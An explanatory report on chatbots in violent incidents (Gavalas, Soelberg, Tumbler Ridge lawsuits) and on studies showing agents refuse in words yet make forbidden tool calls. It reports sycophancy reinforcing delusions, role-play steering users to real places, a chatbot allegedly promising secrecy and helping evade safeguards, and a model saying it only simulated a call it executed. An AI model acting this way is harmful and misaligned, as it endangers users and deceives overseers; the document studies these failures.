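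The full chat log could help show whether Gemini started the delusion. Accounts already differ on who named the chatbot "Xia". The Decoder reports that Gavalas did, while AI Law Wiki's summary of the complaint says the chatbot began calling itself that. If Gemini introduced the name, the marriage and the claim to be conscious, the case that it started the delusion is much stronger than if Gavalas wrote them and Gemini went along with them.

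In Soelberg's case, ChatGPT's main role was to strengthen his delusions. Police reports going back to late 2018 describe drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts, so he was in serious trouble long before he began posting about chatbots in October 2024. Those reports don't show when he began to suspect his mother. But the published replies make it hard to argue that ChatGPT was neutral. It agreed with his suspicions and added new material, such as the hidden symbols in the receipt, which he could treat as further evidence. Its worst reply may have been telling him he was sane, because a person who still wonders whether he is deluded might agree to see a doctor.

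The Gavalas complaint is far stronger on directing. Gavalas would hardly have looked for that truck at those coordinates unless something had told him to, so if the transcripts say what his father claims, it is unusually clear that he would not have made the trip without the chatbot. It is less clear that he would not have died without it about three days later, because the alleged encouragement came alongside crisis referrals and whatever despair the divorce had caused. None of the published replies to Soelberg described above told him to hurt his mother, though advice to test whether she was a spy did steer him towards treating her as an enemy.

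A chatbot can direct an act without having started the belief behind it, and the two problems need different remedies. Screening users for a history of psychosis could protect some people whose delusions a chatbot might strengthen, but it would miss anyone whose delusions began with the chatbot. A rule against sending users to real addresses as part of a fictional mission would have helped in Miami, but it would not have protected Suzanne Adams.

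### How a conversation could feed a delusion

The proposed mechanism has four parts, and it begins with sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. The trouble is that agreement from a source that nearly always agrees carries almost no information. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If the chatbot agrees *n* times, the odds that a suspicion is true should change as follows:

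new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true ÷ chance of agreement if false)ⁿ

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that a relative is spying on him, and asks a chatbot about five odd events. Each time, the chatbot would agree with his suspicion 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Five agreements should then raise his estimate from 1% to only about 1.3%. But if he takes the chatbot for a careful investigator, whose agreement is three times as likely when the suspicion is true as when it is false, his estimate rises to 71%. His logic is sound, but he has misjudged how easily the chatbot agrees. The calculation fits the early stage of a delusion better than the later one, since people with established delusions usually hold on to them whatever the evidence.

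The second part is persistent role-play. A model that has written as a captive wife for weeks will tend to stay in character. It also has trouble telling a believer from an enthusiastic player, because both write things like "I'm outside the building now". A human game master would eventually stop and ask whether the person was really outside the building. Google's statement suggests that Gemini did sometimes break character, so the question for the court may be how quickly it resumed the role.

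Memory lets the story continue from one conversation to the next. Without it, the user has to rebuild the character each time and may notice that he is doing so. A chatbot with memory presents the same character every day, which can look like evidence of a continuous mind. Particle.news' *Father Sues Google, Alleging Gemini Led Son to Suicide After Real-World 'Missions'* reports that the complaint blames Gemini's voice, memory and role-playing features for deepening the son's attachment. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". Internal documents could support or undermine that claim about Google's motive. Voice, memory and role-playing also have obvious ordinary uses.

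Isolation removes the people who might have objected to the delusion. Gavalas saw his father at work, so his father was well placed to notice that something was wrong. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign asset, and after that, any concern from his father could look like part of the plot. Soelberg lived with the person he suspected, so the person closest at hand to correct him was also his nearest target.

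These parts reinforce each other, but most of the evidence that they did so in these two cases comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers and from extracts. Other incidents show some of the same features. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) describes a 35-year-old man in Florida, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, who became attached to a ChatGPT character called Juliette. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and police shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife. A false belief can be fatal even when nobody directs the person to commit violence. In another case, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment set out to meet a Meta chatbot that he took for a real woman, fell on the way and later died.

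### What simulated conversations show

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested how models respond as a user's condition gets worse. They began with 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They had GPT-5 turn these into 2,160 scenarios, 360 per condition, by varying age, gender, income and circumstances. GPT-5 then wrote the user's side of each conversation, following the stages clinicians use to describe how the condition progresses. Homicide had five stages, from witnessing violence to extreme cruelty, and psychosis had four.

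The researchers sent these messages to four models: GPT-5, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play and companionship. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither. Excluding 17,246 opening replies that came before any sign of crisis, it rated 53% as helpful, 10% as neutral and 37% as harmful.

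Homicide and psychosis were among the worst categories. Excluding neutral replies, 54.7% of replies in the homicide scenarios and 49.6% in the psychosis scenarios made things worse, compared with 34.1% for suicide and 23.3% for depression. This fits the idea that developers have trained models to recognise an explicit suicidal statement but have done less about a user who says his neighbours are plotting against him. The models differed widely, with GPT-5 giving helpful replies in 86.7% of cases on average and Euryale in 25.8%.

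The paper also concludes that three of the four models deteriorated badly in the most extreme stage. That conclusion is doubtful, because only homicide has a fifth stage. The earlier stages average in easier conditions such as depression, so a drop at stage 5 could simply mean that homicide is harder throughout. A comparison with each model's results for homicide as a whole is fairer:

| Share of replies rated harmful | Stage 4, all conditions that have one | Stage 5, homicide only | Homicide, all stages |
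|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.7% | 47.7% | 60.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.5% | 34.4% | 41.4% |
| Euryale | 60.5% | 86.5% | 77.4% |

Gemma and Llama gave a smaller share of harmful replies at stage 5 than across the homicide scenarios overall, and only Euryale gave a larger share.

The first stage has the opposite problem. Even GPT-5 gave harmful replies 20.8% of the time there, and the paper suggests models miss early signs of distress. They probably do, but the judge had read a description of the scenario, including how badly it would end, and the model had not. A friendly answer to a mildly suspicious remark looks much worse to someone who knows the user will later turn violent.

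GPT-5's lead also calls for some caution, because GPT-5 wrote the test and a smaller version of GPT-5 marked the answers. The researchers ran all the models without the instructions and extra filters that companies add to their products, so the results for Gemma are a poor guide to how Gemini behaved with Gavalas. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The study's most important limit is that the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated person got worse regardless of the model's replies. The study therefore measured whether the replies were appropriate and could not have detected whether they changed anyone's mind. The conversations were also short, at about 18 exchanges each (157,054 divided by 8,640). One of the real homicide plots the study drew on, a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, involved more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot.

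### What persuasion experiments can and cannot measure

In large trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants discuss political issues with language models and found that these conversations can shift people's opinions. Google DeepMind published a study of harmful manipulation in 2026. This work makes it implausible that a chatbot's words have no influence on what users believe, but neither project measured whether chatbots can persuade people to commit violence.

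A political trial typically asks people how far they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Moving a few points on such a scale has no consequences for the participant, while attacking a stranger means overcoming fear, moral objections and practical obstacles. A chatbot could shift thousands of people slightly on tax policy without affecting anyone's willingness to hurt others. The trials also report averages, which could stay the same even if a chatbot had a catastrophic effect on one user in a million. Gavalas talked with Gemini for about two months, whereas trial participants typically have one conversation and know it is part of a study.

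No ethical experiment could close this gap directly. Researchers would have to try to make people violent, and the likely victims, like Suzanne Adams, would never have agreed to take part. Recruiting people with paranoid beliefs, the group of most interest, would be even worse. The study would also have to be impractically large. If one person in a million committed a serious attack during the study and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need more than 20 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

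Researchers can test parts of the mechanism safely. A trial could measure whether people become more confident in a harmless false belief, such as a wrong answer to a puzzle, when a chatbot agrees with them five times, and whether warning them that it agrees with nearly everyone reduces the effect. A randomised rollout could test changes to sycophancy, as it could test suicide safeguards. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after cases of psychosis emerged. OpenAI could have randomised that change and compared how often users with and without it later described plots against them.

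## Warning the police: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account and decided not to tell the police.

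Jonathan Gavalas's father says that a chatbot persuaded his son of things that were not true. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs mostly allege instead that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar information and encouraged her violent fantasies, and that OpenAI failed to warn anyone. The claim about the warning could stand even if ChatGPT had refused every request, because it concerns what OpenAI's staff knew and did.

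### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of Van Rootselaar's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

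Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before referring a user to police. Edelson, the law firm behind the Raine and Gavalas suits, also says that some of the roughly dozen employees who reviewed the chats wanted to contact Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes a similar account of a staff debate to the Wall Street Journal. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement.

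Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after the ban, using a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. In MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a Royal Canadian Mounted Police spokesman confirms that OpenAI contacted the force after the shooting.

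Banning a user without referring them to the police may be the worst combination for public safety. OpenAI lost track of someone whose messages had alarmed its staff, and nobody else knew there was anything to watch for.

### A looser rule, an apology and the lawsuits

By the time O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had loosened its rule for referring users to the police. Under the new criteria, it can refer a user who never discusses "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June account today, it would refer the account to the police. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

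The letter dates the work with these experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed at least some of its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned. That would have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already read the chats. According to O'Leary, Van Rootselaar's account would have met the new criteria. The letter doesn't say whether anyone rechecked the banned accounts.

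Sam Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In February, Eby had argued for a national threshold for reports by AI companies.

Victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in Northern California, and school staff and students filed 30 more in September. Eby says the new suits came about because OpenAI walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

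The public may soon be able to read much more of the record. On 5 December, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the release of the chats. OpenAI had tried to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI filed an updated motion to dismiss the next day. Two days later, Mark Stacey, the husband of the educational assistant Shannda Aviugana-Durand, filed an amended complaint that quotes the chats.

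### What the chats allegedly contributed

Stacey's complaint alleges that Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she committed gun violence, and that it wrote them, including one in which she attacked an unnamed mall. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026), she also told ChatGPT that she planned to attack a real mall. It allegedly answered that it was not turning her in and that she could tell it anything "and no one would know".

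OpenAI says the complaints quote selectively, and that the complete record of the quoted conversation shows ChatGPT refusing to engage and imploring her to get help immediately. Both sides may be quoting accurately from different messages, as they may be in the Raine case. OpenAI's objection to selective quotation is awkward because it tried to keep the rest secret, though it may have had privacy reasons.

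If the reply about not turning her in is genuine, it was also misleading. ChatGPT could not guarantee that no one would know, because OpenAI's software scans for violent misuse and its staff can read what the software flags.

Van Rootselaar asked for the stories, so they are weak evidence that ChatGPT gave her the idea of an attack. They could have helped her rehearse one or made it feel more normal. But many people write violent fiction without hurting anyone, and we can't tell from one user's log how much difference the stories made.

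The allegations about the information ChatGPT provided are more specific. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter evade its safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The journalist Mark Follman had reported the same thing in September, and the Canadian government said his report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further allegation that ChatGPT advised her on weapon accessories. To show that this advice contributed to the deaths, the plaintiffs would need evidence that she used it and that it changed the attack. How easily she could have found the same material on a website would also matter.

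In judging whether OpenAI should have warned the police, the date of each message matters most. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the complaint, which says Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about violent thoughts in spring 2025. OpenAI banned the account that June, so reviewers could presumably have read those messages. But *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) also lists advice that ChatGPT gave on the day of the attack, which cannot have come through the banned account. Anyone reading the whole record now sees both accounts and knows about the attack, but the reviewers in June had only the first account to go on.

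On 9 December, The Canadian Press' *B.C. mass shooter displayed 'threat enhancers' used by FBI* (2026) reported that, according to the latest filing, the chats contain numerous "threat enhancers", a term the FBI uses in judging threats. As with the 38 flags on Gavalas's account, their weight as evidence depends on when they appeared and how rare they are among harmless users.

OpenAI also points out in its motion that none of Van Rootselaar's messages mention the school or any of the plaintiffs. Without a mention of the school, the police could not have known to guard it, but they could still have visited her. Nobody knows what a visit in June would have achieved. Officers might have found weapons or got her treatment, or they might have left after she told them the messages were only fiction. The attack was eight months later, so even a successful visit might have needed a follow-up.

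The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University make similar allegations. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, sent ChatGPT thousands of messages beforehand, and the family of one of the two people killed alleges that it "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions (Gold, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, 2026). He also allegedly asked when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, though that question could be innocent. The suit says ChatGPT should have had a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime. It says ChatGPT merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). OpenAI also argues that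 it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had reviewed the account and discussed calling the police.

### Tests with pretend attackers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how chatbots respond to users who seem to be planning violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers from the group and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and tried ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

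The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps* concludes that eight of the ten chatbots were regularly willing to help a supposed attacker. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the attacker. DeepSeek ended one conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

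The large differences between chatbots are probably real, and they suggest that developers could prevent many of these answers. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair. A chatbot that refused in all 18 scenarios could still fail on up to about 15% of similar ones. Companies have also released many newer models since December 2025.

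A test like this measures what a chatbot tells someone who has made their intentions fairly obvious. It doesn't measure whether the answer would help a real attacker more than a web search would, or how often the chatbot wrongly refuses a novelist or a worried parent. Like the single-question tests of GPT-4o, it leaves out the effect of months of conversation.

For Tumbler Ridge, the biggest omission is what happens after the reply. A chatbot could refuse all 18 requests while its developer ignored the user, or it could answer them badly while the developer's monitoring system flagged the user the same day. Outsiders could test this only with the developer's cooperation, because a realistic fake threat might send police to someone's door. Developers could put invented conversations in their reviewers' queues, as Doctronic could with faulty prescription renewals, and count how many the reviewers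 would refer to the police. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a benchmark they are developing for conversations about violent extremism, which may improve the testing of replies.

### Acting on what someone wrote

A referral to the police is an action based almost entirely on words. The user writes a message, software flags it, reviewers read it and the company contacts the police, who decide whether to visit. At OpenAI, people decide whether to refer a case, though an agent with access to email could also send a report that nobody asked for. The reviewers are an approval step, and the Tumbler Ridge case illustrates that an approval step can also do harm by blocking a needed action.

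OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people review the context because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. Human review is also essential because attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack this year, and that a detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be attackers.

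Two or three reviewers, each reading 20 cases a day, could review all of these in a year. Deciding whom to report is harder. Suppose that under a strict rule, which requires a target and a time, reviewers report 20% of the flagged attackers and 0.2% of the other flagged users. Under a looser rule, they report 80% of the attackers and 5% of the others.

| Invented example | Attackers reported | Other people reported |
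|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | 90 | 10,000 |
| Looser rule | 72 | 500 |
| Strict rule | 18 | 20 |

The strict rule is right in almost half of its reports, but it misses 72 of the 90 attackers the software found. The looser rule reports 54 more attackers and 480 other people. If the police stop half of the attackers reported to them, the looser rule produces about 18 more mistaken reports for each extra attack they prevent.

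Saving lives is a strong argument for the looser rule. Even if one mistaken visit in 10,000 ended in a death, stopping a school shooting would far outweigh 18 mistaken visits. The argument still holds if only one of the 100 million users is an attacker. The looser rule would then lead to about 1,800 mistaken reports, and 0.18 deaths, per extra attack prevented. But reporting every flag would lead to more than 100,000 further reports per extra attack prevented, and over ten deaths, which is more than Van Rootselaar killed.

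The police can also check their own records, speak to the family and find out whether there are guns in the house. OpenAI can do none of this, so it should need less certainty to call the police than officers should need to detain someone. This only works if officers treat the report as a lead. If they assume the company has already established the danger, while the company expects them to do so, nobody will have properly checked.

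The case for a stricter rule rests mostly on nonfatal harms. The 480 extra people would include thriller writers, angry teenagers and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can cause violent thoughts that horrify the person and that they don't want to act on. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers showed up unannounced. A visit can be much worse for someone who is psychotic, and police had already shot dead the Florida man who believed that OpenAI had killed his chatbot companion. Unlike an OpenAI ban, which a user can appeal, a police visit can't be undone. In a country with a repressive government, even a truthful report could put an innocent user in danger.

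Some people may stop confiding in the chatbot, as with alerts to parents and trusted contacts. Others might move to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. If many real attackers did this, the looser rule would catch fewer of them but still send police to the same innocent people.

The looser rule still seems better for cases like Van Rootselaar's, in which experienced staff have read the messages and some reportedly wanted to call the police. For weaker cases, a company could ask a local mental health team to contact the user, or keep the account open with tighter limits so that reviewers could see whether the user was becoming more dangerous. Keeping the account open is risky if the chatbot still gives dangerous answers.

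Figures would help to settle where the threshold should be. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. Those reports are easier to justify than referrals for violence, because the material is usually illegal and reviewers don't have to predict what anyone will do. For violence, the most useful figures would be how many users OpenAI refers to the police, how often the police find a real threat, and how many attackers had accounts that reviewers saw and did not refer.

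## The same request in chat and as a tool call: matched experiments

The Center for Countering Digital Hate could judge chatbots by their replies because the chatbots could produce nothing else. An agent is harder to judge, since it can write "I can't help with that" and still make the tool call.

The same model produces the words and the call, and training is the most likely reason they disagree. Developers teach refusal mostly by rating written replies to harmful requests. They teach tool use with other examples, in which a tool's description and a request usually lead to a call. A model could learn both habits without learning which should take priority. *Mind the GAP* suggests that models choose their words and tool calls through partly separate processes, but presents this as a hypothesis that its data can't confirm.

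A matched experiment measures how often a model's chat replies and tool calls disagree. Researchers give a model the same harmful request, such as reading a patient's private file without permission, once in plain chat and once with tools available. A person or another model decides whether the chat reply is a refusal. Researchers score the action with ordinary code, which, unlike an AI judge, gives the same result every time. The code might, for example, flag any call that asks for protected health data or leaves the approval field empty.

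### Refusing and acting in the same run

*Mind the GAP*, from February 2026, varies this design by giving the model tools in every run and comparing its final reply with its own tool calls. The researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven harmful requests, some plain and some disguised to get around refusals. The model's standing instructions were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. Including repeats and harmless control requests, the experiment produced 17,420 usable results.

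The benchmark has four main measures:

| Measure | What it means |
|---|---|
| TC-safe | The model attempted no forbidden tool call |
| T-safe | The final reply refused and contained no private data |
| GAP | The reply was T-safe, but the model had attempted a forbidden call |
| LEAK | The model attempted a forbidden call and private data appeared in its reply |

In one pharmaceutical run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling tools to query clinical data and export a document. That run counts as a GAP. A GAP rate of zero is not reassuring by itself, because a model that never refuses has no refusals for its tool calls to contradict.

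Even with the safety instructions, the six models refused in words but still attempted the forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 harmful runs, or about 5%. Nearly half of these cases came from law. Forbidden calls without a clean refusal were more common. With the safety instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 38%. The rates were lower in pharmaceutical runs with neutral instructions, at 90% for Claude and between 15% and 29% for the other five models.

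GPT-5.2's refusals were the least reliable guide to its actions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, it refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude did so in 7% of the runs where it refused in words.

The paper attributes most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools altogether. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11–24% of the time under neutral instructions. But counting only those runs is unfair to a cautious model, because it excludes the runs where the model made no call, which is often the right response to a harmful request. A better check would be whether Claude also avoided tools when users made permitted requests.

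The researchers scored the reply that came after the last tool call, so in some of the 219 cases the model may have looked up a file and then declined to share it. Looking up a patient's file is a smaller breach than passing on its contents. But if the tool had placed an order or sent a payment, a refusal afterwards would have come too late to stop it.

### Requests that models had refused in chat

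Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) used the full matched design in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools and a more insistent or manipulative prompt. Half of the requests, 384, were harmful. Twenty fixed rules defined the forbidden actions.

Their main measure, conditioned divergence, counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

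conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat (75.3%). When it had tools and an ordinary prompt, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289 (51.9%). A developer who tested only the chat version would have counted all 150 as safely refused.

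The published rates also make it possible to work out what happened to the requests that each model had not refused in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

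The third column would contain only zeros if chat refusals carried over perfectly to tool use, and the last two columns would match if refusals did not predict tool use at all. Qwen's last two columns are close to matching, while for Llama a chat refusal went with roughly half the chance of an unsafe call. Command R has the lowest rates, mainly because it seldom used tools. It made calls on only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and all of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe.

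Some transcripts suggest confusion more than willingness. Gemma refused to open a restricted legal file, then offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool. It wrote that it had "only *simulated* the tool call" and would not execute it, but the log contains a real call for privileged material.

Safety instructions helped every model, but to very different degrees. They cut conditioned divergence from 25% under neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Manipulative prompts made Qwen and Mistral worse but had little effect on the other three, so most of the divergence was already present with ordinary prompts.

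### Is it the tools or the wording?

In Gupta and colleagues' study, the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts didn't mention any, so some of the difference in results could come from the wording. A chat model's refusal to open a patient file also has no practical effect if the model couldn't have opened one anyway.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) avoided the wording problem by using the same prompts and rules with and without tools. The test covered two models and 1,500 simulated financial scenarios with clear limits on what the model could do. Both models followed the rules perfectly in text but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools. The setting is narrow, but the result makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to wording.

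Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, went further and added the parts of an agent in stages. They gave eight open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can download and inspect, harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of test tasks for agents:

1. The model received the request in ordinary chat.
2. The researchers added instructions describing it as an autonomous assistant, but gave it no tools.
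3. They showed it the relevant tools, while asking for an answer in prose.
4. They told it to carry out the request with the tools.

The description of an autonomous assistant made little difference. Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models and accounted for 35–88% of the total drop. The instructions at that stage still encouraged tool calls, which conflicted with the request for prose. When the researchers removed that encouragement, seeing the tools still accounted for 23–62% of the drop.

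Between the first stage and the last, refusals fell from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B, the smallest drop, and from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest. Comparing the two models' refusal rates in chat would not have revealed this difference.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested the same small Llama model on different requests. The model's refusal rate fell from 58% to 3% when the researchers added an agent's role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools. The rate had started at 94% in the other study, so it depends heavily on the choice of requests. But in both studies, the model refused very little once it had tools.

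### What changes inside the model

A language model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

harm direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

The further a new request lies along this direction, the more it resembles the harmful examples. The direction is closely related to refusal, so researchers can use it to test whether a model with tools fails to detect harm or detects it and acts anyway.

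Rodríguez and colleagues found that models mostly still recognized harm in requests with tools, but needed a much stronger harm signal before they refused. The harm direction taken from chat ranked a random harmful request with tools above a random harmless one 76–91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With tools, the models refused mainly the worst requests, whereas in chat they also refused those that registered as only mildly harmful.

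Gupta and colleagues found a weaker refusal signal in four of their five models when tools were present, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It removed 90% in Gemma, the fifth, but almost always because Gemma stopped calling any tool, and Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Raising the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed most harmless ones or turned the output into nonsense. The refusal signal is therefore part of the explanation, but it seems to affect whether a model calls tools more than whether those calls are safe.

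The format of the tool descriptions may also contribute. Developers usually write them in a machine-readable format with brackets, labels and data types. Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as plain text and measured how well the refusal signal separated harmful from harmless requests in the small Llama model. The score was 0.93 in chat, 0.74 with the usual format and 0.89 with plain text. Keeping the format but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones raised the score only to 0.78, which suggests that the format lowered it more than the content did. This fits the training explanation, since a model that has seen thousands of such descriptions followed by a call may treat the format as a cue to act.

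They turned this into a safeguard called SafeKeep. The model first judges each request against plain-text tool descriptions, and only requests it considers safe go on to the normal agent. Average refusals of harmful requests rose from 24% to 71% across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The study concludes that SafeKeep preserves the agents' usefulness, but its figures imply that they handled fewer harmless requests correctly. The accuracy score covers equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the share of harmless requests handled correctly must have fallen from about 98% to about 89%. At that rate, a pharmacy's agent could turn away roughly one legitimate customer in ten.

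Words and actions are not completely separate, however, because training a model only on text can also change its tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven small models with a tool that could only read web pages. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. The researchers then trained the models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which included tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in the three models that still made at least 95% of their harmless calls. The other four models lost some or all of their normal tool use or produced garbled calls, and the researchers trained each model only once, so this is not yet a dependable fix.

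### Models that read images

Tools can also weaken refusals when they only gather information. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 image-reading models harmful questions about pictures, such as how to pick the pocket of the person shown. In some runs, the models had tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. The researchers scored the final answer, not an action.

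Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. These increases are far smaller than the drops in refusal described above. But Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 15 percentage points more often with Google's built-in image agent than without it, so the researchers' own simple tool set-up was not the only cause.

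One of their two explanations is *context dilution*, in which the results of tool calls pile up until the original request is a small part of what the model is processing. Failures did rise with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that is going to refuse is less likely to keep calling tools. There is stronger evidence from a second test, in which repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures in every model. A "zoom" tool that returned the same picture increased failures as much as a real one, so the information from the tools doesn't seem to be the problem.

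With *safety focus displacement*, the model concentrates on describing what the tools found. Among cases where the model refused both with and without tools, 52% of the replies with tools opened by describing the image, compared with about 19% of those without. This shows a change in style, but since every reply compared was a refusal, it doesn't show that describing the image causes unsafe answers.

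### Do newer models have the same problem?

Several of the models in these experiments were small or already old. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four more recent models in October, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model on its own and inside five scientific agents, which surround the model with instructions, tools and other software.

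The results for plain requests are encouraging because newer models were affected less. An agent called DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72%. The increase was 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and zero for GPT-6-Luna. None of the other four agents raised GPT-6-Luna's rate either.

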